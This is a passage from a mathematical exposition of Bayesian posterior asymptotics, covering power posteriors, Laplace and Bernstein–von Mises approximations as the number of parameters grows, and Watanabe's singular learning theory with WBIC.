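where g is the prior density and f₂ and f₃ are the second and third derivatives of the average negative log-likelihood, all at θ̂. The first part comes from the slope of the prior and the second from the skewness of the likelihood. For the coin with 60 per cent heads and a uniform prior, the formula gives −0.2/(nα), which agrees with the exact Beta mean.

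Convergence to the normal distribution is too weak to prove the second threshold. Even if the posterior's moments also converge, it implies only that the difference between the posterior mean and θ̂ is small compared with the posterior width, 1/√(nα). When α vanishes, this width is much larger than 1/√n. Ray and colleagues therefore expand the log-likelihood to third order and prove a new Laplace approximation.

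They also check the second threshold by simulating a correctly specified logistic regression model, which has no closed-form posterior. At each sample size, they average √n times the difference between the posterior mean and θ̂ over 100 data sets. This average grows with n for α = 0.5n^(−3/4), stays about constant for α = 0.5n^(−1/2) and shrinks towards zero for α = 0.5n^(−1/4).

In all these regimes with α → 0 and nα → ∞, credible sets contain θ0 with probability tending to one, because the posterior is much wider than the sampling error. In the normal-mean example with α = 0.1, the 95 per cent credible interval extends about six sampling standard deviations on either side of its centre.

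### Powers chosen from the data

To find out which regime occurs in practice, Ray and colleagues simulate a linear regression. The response depends on three independent standard normal variables plus standard normal noise, but the fitted model includes only the last two. The model is correct if the omitted variable's coefficient is 0 and wrong if it is 1. The prior on each coefficient is standard normal, and the model fixes the noise variance at 1.

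They compare the distributions of the power α selected by five tuning methods over 1,000 simulated data sets at each of n = 100, 1,000 and 5,000, except that they use only 100 data sets for SafeBayes at n = 5,000. Bayesian cross-validation chooses the power that maximises the log predictive density of each observation given the others, averaged over all observations. A variant replaces the posterior with a simpler approximation. A third method splits the data 70 to 30 and chooses the power that minimises the squared prediction error on the smaller part. For these three methods, the table gives the exponent γ from fitting α = Cn^γ to the selected powers.

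| Method | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian cross-validation | −0.63 | −1.04 |
| Bayesian cross-validation with approximate posterior | −0.63 | −1.04 |
| Split into training and test data | −0.63 | −0.61 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for Bayesian cross-validation are −0.66 to −0.59 for the correct model and −1.05 to −1.03 for the wrong one. The other two methods, ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation of the squared error and SafeBayes, select powers that approach a constant.

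Under the wrong model, Bayesian cross-validation selects an α that scales as n^−1.04. This is at or just below the lower threshold, so the posterior does not concentrate at θ0. A rough calculation gives the reason. Omitting a variable doubles the variance of the prediction errors from 1 to 2, but the model fixes the noise variance at 1. The predictive distribution can be wide enough only if the coefficients remain uncertain, which requires nα to stay bounded. For large n, the expected log predictive density in this simulation is highest at about α = 1.7/n.

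The exponent of −0.63 lies between the two thresholds, so these posteriors have a normal limit but their means are not equivalent to θ̂. The fit excludes about half of the runs, in which the selected power exceeded one million and Ray and colleagues recorded it as infinite. An infinite power puts the entire posterior at θ̂.

Ray and colleagues do not settle what causes this split, but fluctuations in the residual variance would produce it for Bayesian cross-validation. Under a correct model, the average squared prediction error is above 1 in about half of the samples and below 1 in the rest. A wider posterior improves the predictions when the error is above 1, but when it is below 1, the best available choice is a posterior with zero width.

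The resulting posterior has two possible limits, so Ray and colleagues describe it as a mixture of a normal distribution and a point mass at θ̂. They prove convergence in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation would not work here because the total variation distance between a point mass and any continuous distribution is 1.

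Ray and colleagues also apply the five methods to the wages of 28,155 men in the 1988 US Current Population Survey, using subsamples of increasing size and three regression models. No method selects powers that vanish like 1/n, and Bayesian cross-validation selects an effectively infinite power under all three models. Here they estimate the noise variance from the data, so the predictive distribution no longer depends on the posterior's width to match the prediction errors.

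## What changes when the number of parameters grows with the data?

The normal limits above assume that the number of parameters d stays fixed while the sample size n tends to infinity. In practice, larger data sets usually come with larger models. In the running example, a statistician has d = 1,000 coefficients and n = 10⁶ observations, and needs to know whether n is large enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

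### The mass lies in a shell

In a d-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I/n, where I is the identity matrix, the squared distance between a random draw and zero is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean 1/n and variance 2/n². The distance is therefore about √(d/n), and its standard deviation is about 1/√(2n), which does not grow with d.

In the running example, 95 per cent of the posterior mass lies at distances between 0.0302 and 0.0330 from the peak. A draw falls within half the typical distance from the peak with probability below 10⁻¹³⁸. The density is highest at the peak, but the volume at distance r grows like r^(d−1), so almost all of the mass lies in a thin shell.

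A neighbourhood must extend past this shell to contain nearly all the posterior mass. When d was fixed, nδ_n² only had to tend to infinity, but now it must exceed d. A ball of radius R√(d/n) with R > 1 leaves out at most exp(−(R − 1)²d/2) of the mass, which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for R = 1.2 in the running example. A ball of radius 3/√n contains 99.7 per cent of the mass for one parameter but almost none of it for 1,000.

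For the posterior to concentrate at a point, the shell must also shrink, which requires d/n → 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ has an error of the same size as the shell's radius. For normal data with an unknown mean vector, θ̂ lies about √(d/n) from θ0, so a typical posterior draw lies about √(2d/n) from θ0, or 0.045 in the running example.

### From d³/n to d²/n

The lower end of Laplace's window for the radius is now √(d/n), while the upper end, which keeps the cubic remainder negligible, is still n^(−1/3). A radius between them exists only if d is much smaller than n^(1/3), that is, if d³/n → 0. Putting the shell's radius into the bound on the remainder gives the same condition:

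n M δ_n³ / 6 = (M/6) √(d³/n)

where M is the largest third derivative of f along any single direction. In the running example the bound is 5.3M. With M = 1, it allows the quadratic approximation to misstate the likelihood by a factor of about 200.

Spokoiny obtains the condition d³/n → 0 by multiplying the squared standardised radius, which is of order d, by the relative error of the curvature within that radius, which is of order √(d/n). The product is of order √(d³/n). Panov and Spokoiny (2013), in *Finite Sample Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems*, show that the same condition suffices when only a few of the parameters are of interest. They also give a model in which the normal limit fails as d approaches n^(1/3), which is 100 when n is a million.

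The bound on the remainder uses the worst point of the shell, and most points are much better. Write x = y/√n with y standard normal. The cubic term in the exponent is then c(y)/√n, where c(y) is one sixth of the third derivative of f applied to y three times. The average of c(y) is zero because c is odd. A formula of Katsevich and Katsevich gives its variance as

¼ ‖∇Δf‖² + ⅙ ‖∇³f‖²

Here Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f, and ‖∇³f‖² is the sum of the squares of all third derivatives, both at the peak. Each squared norm is at most M²d², so the standard deviation of the cubic term is at most 0.65Md/√n. In the running example this bound is 0.65M, about an eighth of the worst-case bound, and the ratio of the worst-case bound to this one grows like √d.

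The average size of the cubic term largely determines the total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution fitted to its peak. Anya Katsevich's *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) bounds this distance by δ₃√(d²/n), where δ₃ measures the third derivative relative to the curvature. The bound relaxes the condition of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem from d³/n → 0 to d²/n → 0, provided that δ₃ stays bounded.

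Some models need d²/n → 0 for the normal approximation to hold. Let f(x) = ½‖x‖²(1 + x₁) near the peak, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x, and let f grow steadily further out. The curvature in each of the other d − 1 directions is 1 + x₁, so the peak is slightly wider in each of them where x₁ is negative. Together they change the volume by a factor of about exp(−dx₁/2). Multiplying this by exp(−nx₁²/2) gives a normal distribution for x₁ with mean −d/(2n) and variance 1/n. Its centre is d/(2√n) standard deviations from the peak, which is half a standard deviation in the running example. The total variation distance from the fitted normal distribution is then about 0.2, and it stays there as n grows if d²/n stays at 1.

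How the threshold depends on d also varies with how much information the data carry about each parameter. Suppose a model has d unknown Poisson rates and the data contain about m events for each. Under a flat prior on the log rates, the posterior is a product of d one-dimensional distributions. Each differs from normal by a distance of order 1/√m, and the joint posterior differs from normal by a distance of order √(d/m).

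- If every observation includes a count for every rate, m is proportional to n, and the normal approximation needs only d/n → 0.
- If each observation concerns a single rate, m is proportional to n/d, and the condition is d²/n → 0.
- If the rates themselves also fall like 1/d, m is proportional to n/d², and the condition is d³/n → 0.

The failure that Panov and Spokoiny found at n^(1/3) is therefore compatible with the newer bounds if δ₃ grows with d in their example.

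An informative prior can reduce the number of parameters that matter. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022), another paper by Spokoiny, replaces d with an effective dimension, which is the sum over all directions of the share of the posterior precision that comes from the data. For example, if the data contribute precision n in every direction and a Gaussian prior contributes j⁴ in direction j, the effective dimension at n = 10⁶ is about 35, however large d is. Concentration requires the effective dimension to be small compared with n. In this example, the paper's error for the normal approximation is of order √(35³/n), or about 0.2.

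### Beyond d²/n

If d/n → 0 but d²/n does not, the posterior concentrates even though the normal approximation can fail. Katsevich and Katsevich showed in 2026 that derivatives at the peak still determine the integral in this range. They move the peak to zero, rescale the parameters so that the Hessian of f there is the identity matrix, and study

I(n) = (n/2π)^(d/2) ∫ g(x) exp(−n f(x)) dx, with f(0) = 0 and g(0) = 1

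Laplace's formula, in this notation, is I(n) ≈ 1. Their theorem states that for every fixed L ≥ 1,

log I(n) = b₁/n + b₂/n² + … + b_(L−1)/n^(L−1) + remainder

where the remainder is at most of order d^(L+1)/n^L and the coefficient b_k is at most of order d^(k+1). (If d is smaller than about log n, the remainder includes further factors of log n.) For L = 1 there are no corrections, and the theorem gives Laplace's formula with an error of order d²/n. When g is constant,

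b₁ = ⅛ ‖∇Δf‖² + (1/12) ‖∇³f‖² − ⅛ Δ²f

where Δ²f applies the sum of second derivatives twice. With one parameter, b₁/n is the 1/n correction to Laplace's formula.

| L | Largest allowed order of d | At n = 10⁶ | Remainder order, d = 1,000 | Remainder order, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below n^(1/2) | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | below n^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 3 | below n^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
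| 4 | below n^(4/5) | 63,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 |

The orders omit constants that depend on L and f. In the running example, d/n = 0.001 and d²/n = 1, so Laplace's formula alone is not guaranteed to be accurate, but adding one correction reduces the remainder to order 0.001.

When d²/n is large, we need to expand the logarithm of the integral rather than the integral itself. An integral of size exp(b₁/n), with b₁/n of order d²/n, has the series 1 + b₁/n + ½(b₁/n)² + …, which contains every power of d²/n, so no fixed number of terms is accurate. In the expansion of the logarithm, b₁/n is a single term, and the next is only of order d³/n².

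Katsevich and Katsevich illustrate this with f(x) = ½‖x‖² + ‖x‖⁴/24. Throughout the shell, ‖x‖² is close to d/n, so the quartic term contributes about d²/(24n) to the exponent. The exact coefficient of 1/n is b₁ = −d²/24 − d/12. The table compares the approximations at n = 10⁶.

| | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| I(n), accurate value | 0.959 | 0.0156 |
| Laplace's formula | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + b₁/n | 0.958 | −3.2 |
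| exp(b₁/n) | 0.959 | 0.0155 |

With 10,000 parameters, the additive correction gives a negative value for the integral of a positive function, while the exponential correction gives a value within 1 per cent of the true value.

### The proof and its assumptions

The proof first localises by splitting the integral at radius R√(d/n), where R can be a constant once d exceeds a multiple of log n. The part outside this radius is at most 5R^(2L) d^(L+1)/n^L times the part inside. The bound on the outside part assumes that f is at least a fixed multiple of the smallest of three functions: ‖x‖²/2, √(d/n)‖x‖ and d^(−1/(2L)) log(1 + ‖x‖). Far from the peak, f therefore needs to grow only logarithmically.

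Inside the ball, Katsevich and Katsevich change variables with a polynomial map that removes the terms of order 3 to 2L + 1 from f, instead of replacing f with its quadratic approximation. The remaining non-quadratic terms are of order ‖x‖^(2L+2), and multiplying them by n gives d^(L+1)/n^L on the shell. The map also changes volumes, which adds terms to the exponent, but these are proportional to d instead of n. Each repetition of the procedure multiplies the unwanted terms by another factor of d/n, until only linear and quadratic terms matter and the integral is Gaussian.

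The same maps produce approximate draws from the posterior. For L = 1 and constant g, the recipe has two steps:

1. Draw S from a normal distribution with covariance I/n and mean −∇Δf/(3n).
2. Return S minus one sixth of the vector that the third derivative of f gives when applied twice to S.

In the example f(x) = ½‖x‖²(1 + x₁), the first step moves the mean of x₁ by about −d/(3n) and the second by about −d/(6n). Together they give the shift of −d/(2n) that the fitted normal distribution misses. The total variation error of the recipe is of order d²/n, compared with d/√n for the normal distribution. Both d²/n and d/√n equal 1 in the running example, so the statistician would need the L = 2 version. Its error is of order d³/n², but it uses five derivatives of f. For averages of smooth functions, a closed formula achieves d³/n² with three derivatives.

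The theorem is harder to apply than the orders suggest, because it assumes that the derivatives of f near the peak, up to order 2L + 2, have bounds that do not depend on d. Katsevich and Katsevich check this for an idealised logistic regression that uses the expected log-likelihood. They assume that every feature vector X has length at most C and that every eigenvalue of the average of XXᵀ is at least c. These d eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of X, which is at most C², so d cannot exceed C²/c. The example therefore does not cover a growing number of parameters when c and C are fixed.

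If the features are instead independent standard normal variables, their vectors have length about √d. A single observation can then contribute a term of order d³/n to the sixth derivative, which is 1,000 in the running example, and the assumption for L = 2 fails. The conclusion may still hold, because Katsevich and Katsevich suspect that their assumption is stricter than necessary, but they leave the question open.

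### Bounds that a user can compute

Thresholds describe sequences of problems, but a user has one data set and wants to know how close its posterior is to normal. A useful bound therefore needs explicit constants and cannot involve θ0. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2025), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, provide bounds of this kind. Let θ̄ be the most probable parameter under the posterior. In simplified form, the total variation distance between the posterior and the normal distribution fitted at θ̄ is at most

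A d/√n + exp(−B(√n − √d)²) + C n^(d/2) exp(−nκ)

The terms follow the localisation argument for a ball of fixed radius around θ̄. The term with A bounds the error inside the ball, the term with B bounds the normal mass outside it, and the term with C bounds the posterior mass outside it. Users calculate A, B, C and κ from the model and the data, and all four may depend on d.

The number κ is how far the log-posterior, divided by n, drops below its maximum outside the ball. Kasprzak and colleagues assume that this drop is positive, which is Miller's separation condition applied to one data set. They don't assume concavity or anything about how the data were generated, so the bounds also hold for misspecified models. The prior density only has to be differentiable, bounded and bounded away from zero near the peak.

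The bound on the posterior mass outside the neighbourhood is negligible only if nκ exceeds (d/2) log n by a margin. The logarithm enters for the same reason as in the rate conditions. In the running example, this requires κ to be above 0.0069. If κ is smaller, the bound gives no information, even if the posterior is close to normal.

A small total variation distance does not guarantee an accurate mean. Moving 0.1 per cent of a distribution's mass by 1,000 standard deviations changes the total variation distance by at most 0.001 but moves the mean by one standard deviation. Kasprzak and colleagues therefore also bound the Wasserstein distance, which controls the error in the mean, and a related distance for the covariance. The leading terms are of order d/√n for the mean and d^(3/2)/√n for the covariance, both measured on the scale of √n(θ − θ̄). With 10 parameters and 10,000 observations,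 these are 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constants. In the running example they are 1 and 32, which are too large to guarantee a good approximation unless the constants are very small.

The dependence on d and n in the bounds for total variation and for the mean cannot be improved in general. Kasprzak and colleagues calculate the constants for several standard models, including logistic regression with a Student's t prior, which is heavy-tailed and gives a posterior that is not log-concave. They report informative bounds on real data. Each model needs its own derivation and a series of numerical optimisations, which become burdensome as models grow.

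They also give a version centred at θ̂, with a width that does not depend on the prior. This version can be much less accurate when the sample is small and the prior is strong, such as the Beta(50, 50) prior for the coin.

### When d is proportional to n

If d/n tends to a positive constant, the shell's radius √(d/n) does not shrink, and the posterior need not concentrate at any point. The prior also keeps its influence as n grows. Suppose each observation is a normal vector with unknown mean θ and covariance I, and the prior gives each of the d coordinates of θ an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimate has expected total squared error d/n. The posterior has precision n + d in each coordinate, so its mean has expected total squared error d/(n + d), averaged over the prior.

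| d/n | Error of maximum-likelihood estimate | Error of posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000999 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The classical theory treats the two estimates as equivalent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that in the proportional regime one can calculate each estimate's error and compare the two. It reports that the resulting formulas agree very well with performance on practical data.

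When the posterior does not concentrate, derivatives at the peak no longer determine the evidence, so researchers use other methods. Zou and Reeves (2026), in *Gaussian Comparison Theorems for High-Dimensional Posterior Inference*, treat the log-likelihood as a random function of the parameter and compare it with a Gaussian random function that has a similar mean and covariance. The posterior can still be far from normal and have several peaks.

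The first theorem bounds the difference between the expected log evidence of the two models. The bound adds up the largest difference in means, the largest difference in covariances, and the third absolute moments of the contributions from independent observations. The third moments are small when there are many weak observations.

A convexity argument then extends the result to the posterior's mean squared error and variance. Each is approximately the slope of the expected log evidence with respect to a small change in the log-likelihood. The slope of a convex function at a point lies between the slopes of its chords on either side, so two convex functions that are close together also have similar slopes, except where one has a kink. A kink corresponds to a phase transition, where the error of the posterior mean can jump and the theorem gives only upper and lower bounds.

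In one of the models covered by Zou and Reeves's framework, the unknown is a vector u of d entries, each of which could be 1 or −1. The data contain a noisy value of u_i u_j/√d for every pair of entries, so the number of observations is about d²/2 rather than proportional to d. Each entry appears in about d observations, but each of those carries information of order 1/d about it. The total information per entry therefore stays bounded as d grows, and the posterior can remain uncertain about a fixed share of the entries at every d.

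Zou and Reeves show that replacing Gaussian noise with other kinds of data, such as the presence or absence of links in a network, leaves the limiting mean squared error unchanged if the first two moments match suitably. Their results do not extend to the full posterior distribution, and existing proofs for that case rely on additional symmetry and concentration properties.

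## What if the best parameters form a curve or surface?

Laplace's formula and the normal limits assume a single best parameter θ0. In many widely used models, a whole curve or surface of parameters has zero excess loss. Localisation still works for these models, but the neighbourhood changes shape, and a number called the learning coefficient replaces d/2.

### Why many parameters can be equally good

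Consider a neural network with one input, fixed at 1, one hidden unit and no activation function. Its output is the product ab of its two weights. If the observations are this output plus normal noise with variance ½, and the source has mean zero, the excess loss is

K(a, b) = a²b²

Every parameter with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, so the best parameters in the square from −1 to 1 form a cross. Larger networks have the same redundancy, because a hidden unit's input weights have no effect when its output weight is zero.

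*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) gives a similar example from low-rank regression, where the coefficient matrix is a product UVᵀ of two narrow matrices. For any invertible matrix R, replacing U by UR and V by VR⁻ᵀ leaves the product unchanged, so every optimum belongs to a continuous family.

Mixtures have this problem when they contain more components than the true distribution. Suppose we fit αN(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α)N(μ₂, 1) to data from N(0, 1). The fit is perfect if both means are zero, whatever α is. It is also perfect if α = 1 and μ₁ = 0, whatever μ₂ is, or if α = 0 and μ₂ = 0, whatever μ₁ is. The optimal parameters form three lines in a three-dimensional space.

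Along such a line, K stays at zero, so its second derivative in that direction is zero and the Hessian's determinant is zero. Laplace's formula divides by the square root of this determinant, so it gives an infinite value.

Sometimes we can remove the redundant parameters. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, studies linear regression with d coefficients when the data can determine only r combinations of them. The likelihood is flat in the other d − r directions, so the model is equivalent to a regular one with r parameters. If we count all d parameters, the Bayesian information criterion understates the log evidence by about ((d − r)/2) log n, which is 18.4 when d = 6, r = 2 and n = 10,000.

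The function a²b² cannot be reduced this way. All second derivatives of K vanish at the origin, where the two lines cross, so no change of variables makes K quadratic there.

### The volume of a level set

We can still define the neighbourhood by its level, as the set of parameters with K(θ) ≤ ε_n. What changes is its volume. For a²b², the condition K ≤ t means |ab| ≤ √t. In the quadrant where a and b are positive, every b qualifies if a ≤ √t, and otherwise b can be at most √t/a. The area in that quadrant is therefore

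√t + ∫ from √t to 1 of (√t/a) da = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t))

and the whole square contains four times as much. At t = 10⁻⁴, the area is about 0.22. For the regular loss a² + b² it is πt, or 0.0003.

In general, let V(t) again be the prior probability that K(θ) ≤ t. If K is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near each point, and the prior density is smooth and positive, then for small t

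V(t) ≈ C t^λ (log(1/t))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, or the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, while a²b² has λ = ½ and m = 2.

An equivalent definition of λ and m uses the prior average of K(θ)^z as a function of z. This function has its largest pole at −λ, and m is the order of that pole. For K(θ) = a²b² with a uniform prior, the average is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at −½.

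For the mixture, λ is 3/4, according to a result by Aoyagi cited in Imai's *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019). With α fixed between 0 and 1, a small excess loss t requires the mixture's mean to be within order √t of 0 and its variance to be within order √t of 1. The extra variance is proportional to the square of the gap between μ₁ and μ₂, so the gap can be as large as order t^(1/4). Multiplying the widths for the mean and the gap gives t^(1/2) × t^(1/4) = t^(3/4), and the exponent is λ. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

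The learning coefficient λ also depends on the true distribution. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers a network whose hidden unit raises its input to the power r ≥ 2, so the network's output is proportional to ba^r. If the true output is zero, λ is 1/(2r) and m = 1. If the true output is any other value that the network can produce inside the parameter set, λ is ½.

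### Resolution of singularities

For a product of powers, we can read off λ directly. Suppose K = u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d) and the prior density is proportional to |u₁|^(h₁) × … × |u_d|^(h_d). A single coordinate satisfies u_j^(2k_j) ≤ t with a prior probability of order t^((h_j+1)/(2k_j)). For small t the smallest exponent dominates, so

λ = smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. Each additional tie contributes a factor of log(1/t). For a²b² both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, which gives λ = ½ twice.

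Most loss functions are not products of powers, but Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of coordinates, called a resolution of singularities, can turn any analytic function into one locally. If this takes several overlapping coordinate systems, λ is the smallest value over all of them, and m is the largest number of ties in any one system that attains this value.

The regular loss K = a² + b² shows how a change of coordinates works. Setting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponents. The factor u² gives k = 1, and the change of variables multiplies areas by |u|, which gives h = 1. Therefore λ = (h + 1)/(2k) = 1, which is d/2.

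Watanabe works out a harder case from a small neural network with three parameters:

K(a, b, c) = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

He uses four coordinate systems. In one of them, a and b stay the same and c = ab(bv − 1), where v is the new third coordinate. Then ab + c = ab²v, and K = a²b⁴(v² + 1). The change of variables multiplies volumes by |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and b gives (2 + 1)/4 = ¾. None of the other systems gives a smaller value, so λ = ¾ and m = 1.

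### Watanabe's free-energy theorem

Watanabe's proof for random data starts with the coarse localisation from the discussion of rates, which discards the parameters above a small level of excess loss. Inside the remaining level set, he changes to coordinates where K is a product of powers, K = u^(2k) for short. The empirical excess loss then takes the form

nK_n = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u)

where ξ_n(u) is a random function with mean zero that approaches a Gaussian process as n grows. Since u^k equals √K up to its sign, the fluctuation is proportional to √(nK), as it was in a regular model.

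The last step integrates over levels t. With s = nt, the prior mass near level t is proportional to

n^(−λ) (log n − log s)^(m−1) s^(λ−1) ds

and the likelihood contributes a factor of exp(−s ± √s ξ_n). The integral over s stays bounded, so the evidence relative to the likelihood at θ0 is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Write L_n(θ) for the average negative log-likelihood and let θ0 be any of the optimal parameters. The free energy is then

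n L_n(θ0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

where R_n converges in distribution and therefore stays bounded in probability. In a regular model this is the expansion behind the Bayesian information criterion. Watanabe's conditions include a closed and bounded parameter set, a log-likelihood ratio that is analytic in θ, and a prior density that is the product of an analytic function and a smooth positive one.

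For a²b² we can check the formula exactly. With a uniform prior and a sample whose mean is zero, the evidence relative to the likelihood at θ0 is, for large n,

(√π/4) (log n + 1.96)/√n

At n = 10,000 this is 0.050, whereas the loss a² + b² would give 0.00008.

The term λ log n can also be read as a description length. Any parameter with an excess loss below 1/n describes n observations about as well as θ0. If the set of these parameters has prior probability V, singling it out takes log₂(1/V) bits. At n = 10,000, that is about 4 bits for a²b² and 14 bits for a² + b². Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a related result about the Solomonoff distribution, which gives each string the probability that a universal computer produces it when run on a program of random bits. For models that a computer can evaluate, the negative logarithm of this probability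 is at most Watanabe's expansion plus a term that is bounded in probability. They build on a code that Einar Urdshals and colleagues constructed in 2025, whose excess length has the same λ log n − (m − 1) log log n form.

### The variance condition

The factor √K in the fluctuation comes from an assumption about the log ratio f = log(p(X|θ0)/p(X|θ)). Its average is K(θ). Watanabe requires a constant c > 0 such that, for all θ with small excess loss,

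average of f ≥ c × average of f²

The standard deviation of nK_n is then at most √(nK(θ)/c), which is small compared with the drift nK(θ) once nK(θ) is large. The condition also ensures that f itself, not just its average, contains the factor u^k.

With this bound, the shell argument for regular models carries over with λ in place of d/2. For m = 1 the integral outside the level ε_n, divided by the integral inside, is at most a random factor that is bounded in probability times

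Γ(λ, nε_n/2) / γ(λ, 3nε_n/2)

If m is larger, both integrals gain a factor of (log n)^(m−1), which cancels. The posterior mass outside the neighbourhood therefore vanishes whenever nε_n → ∞, just as in a regular model.

For a²b² with nε_n = 4.5 and a sample mean of zero, the posterior puts 0.18 per cent of its mass outside the neighbourhood at n = 10,000, rising to 0.27 per cent as n grows. The limit is the same as for a normal mean with one parameter, because both have λ = ½. At n = 10,000 the neighbourhood covers 10 per cent of the square, compared with 0.04 per cent for a² + b².

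A level no longer corresponds to one radius. Far from the origin, the neighbourhood where a²b² ≤ ε_n extends about √ε_n on either side of each line, or 0.02 in this example. Where the lines cross, it reaches the point a = b = ε_n^(1/4), or 0.15.

The variance condition holds if the model contains the source, or if θ0 is unique and K has positive curvature there in every direction. It can fail when the model is singular and does not contain the source. Nagayasu and Watanabe show that it fails whenever two optimal parameters give different distributions, because the log ratio of those distributions has mean zero but a positive mean square.

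A single optimal parameter doesn't guarantee the condition either. Suppose each observation is a pair of independent normal variables with variance 1, and the model assumes means θ and θ². If the true means are 0 and ½, the expected loss is ½(θ² + (θ² − ½)²) plus a constant, so

K(θ) = ½θ⁴

The θ² terms cancel, and θ0 = 0 is the unique optimum. But the variance of the log ratio is θ² + θ⁴, which is far larger than K(θ) when θ is near zero.

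Let Z be √n times the sample mean of the first variable. Near zero, nK_n(θ) is approximately ½nθ⁴ − √n θZ, which has its minimum near θ = (Z/(2√n))^(1/3). At n = 10⁶ and Z = 1, the posterior centres near 0.08, about 15 posterior standard deviations from θ0. At that centre nK(θ) is about 20, so a neighbourhood of level log n/n would exclude most of the posterior, although nε_n = log n tends to infinity. Since nK(θ) at the centre grows like n^(1/3), the level has to be much larger than n^(−2/3). Watanabe's formula also fails here, since the minimum of nK_n is about −60 and λ log n is only 3.5.

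Other researchers have adapted the condition to data that are not identically distributed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses an adapted version to extend the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

### Concentration on a set

When the optimal parameters form a curve, more data concentrate the posterior near the curve, but not necessarily at one point on it. Suppose the true mean in the two-weight network is 0.25 instead of 0. The optimal parameters satisfy ab = 0.25, so |a| can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 1. As n grows, the posterior density of a approaches a multiple of 1/|a| on this range. The posterior probability that |a| is below 0.5 therefore approaches one half, rather than 0 or 1.

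When the true mean is zero, the posterior eventually concentrates at the crossing because the level sets are widest there, but this takes an extremely large sample. If the sample mean is zero, the posterior probability that |a| or |b| exceeds 0.1 is 82 per cent at n = 10,000 and still 31 per cent at n = 10¹².

Predictions converge much faster, because they depend only on the product ab, which the data determine to within order 1/√n. Plummer recommends working with such quantities, which take the same value at all parameters that give the same distribution. In his symmetric mixture with means μ and −μ, for example, the distribution determines |μ| but not the sign of μ.

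The learning coefficient λ also determines how good the predictions are. The Bayesian predictive distribution averages p(x|θ) over the posterior. Watanabe explains in his 2007 paper that if the model contains the source, the expected divergence of this average from the source is approximately λ/n. In a regular model with d parameters, it is d/(2n). The two-weight network with true mean zero therefore has about half the prediction error of a regular two-parameter model, or slightly less because of the multiplicity.

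### Estimating the free energy with a tempered posterior

Watanabe's formula cannot be used directly, because λ depends on the unknown source. His widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) does not require λ. It is the average of nL_n(θ) under the tempered posterior with power β = 1/log n.

To see why one average can replace the evidence, define

F(β) = −log ∫ π(θ) exp(−βnL_n(θ)) dθ

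The slope of F at β is the average of nL_n under the posterior with power β. F(0) = 0 and F(1) is the free energy, so the free energy equals the average slope of F between 0 and 1. It therefore equals the slope at some power β*, which is unique because the slope decreases in β. Watanabe proves that β* log n tends to 1.

The level sets explain the choice of power. Under the tempered posterior, the density of t = K(θ) is roughly proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt) if m = 1. So nβK(θ) approximately follows a Gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean is λ. The average of nK(θ) is then λ/β, and choosing β = 1/log n turns this into λ log n. Replacing K by K_n adds a random error:

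WBIC = n L_n(θ0) + λ log n + U_n √(λ log n / 2) + a bounded term

Here U_n has mean zero and, if the model contains the source, a variance below 1. With λ = ¾ and n = 10,000, the standard deviation of the error is at most 1.9, while λ log n is 6.9. U_n is zero in regular models and for a²b², where k = 1 and the fluctuations at u and −u cancel. They do not cancel in Watanabe's three-parameter example, where k = 2 in the coordinate that determines λ.

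The criterion does not reproduce the log log n term. The table compares the criterion with the exact free energy for a²b² and a sample mean of zero, after subtracting nL_n(θ0) from every entry.

| n | Exact free energy | ½ log n − log log n | WBIC | Ordinary Bayesian information criterion, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 3.01 | 2.38 | 3.58 | 9.21 |
| 10⁶ | 4.96 | 4.28 | 5.86 | 13.82 |

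The error of WBIC grows slowly, like log log n, but the ordinary criterion is much further off.

Imai identifies another error, of constant size. On average, WBIC overestimates the two leading terms of the log evidence by the singular fluctuation ν, which measures how much the log-likelihood of individual observations varies over the posterior and equals d/2 in a regular, correct model. Imai estimates ν from the same posterior draws and subtracts it. He tested the correction on two regression models for the strength of pine wood and on the two-component mixture with data from N(0, 1). The table gives his average log evidences.

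| Data and model | Reference value | WBIC | Corrected WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, density | −310.13 | −308.09 | −310.10 |
| Pine, resin-adjusted density | −301.70 | −299.33 | −300.83 |
| Mixture, n = 50 | −74.32 | −73.36 | −73.90 |
| Mixture, n = 200 | −288.84 | −287.81 | −288.40 |

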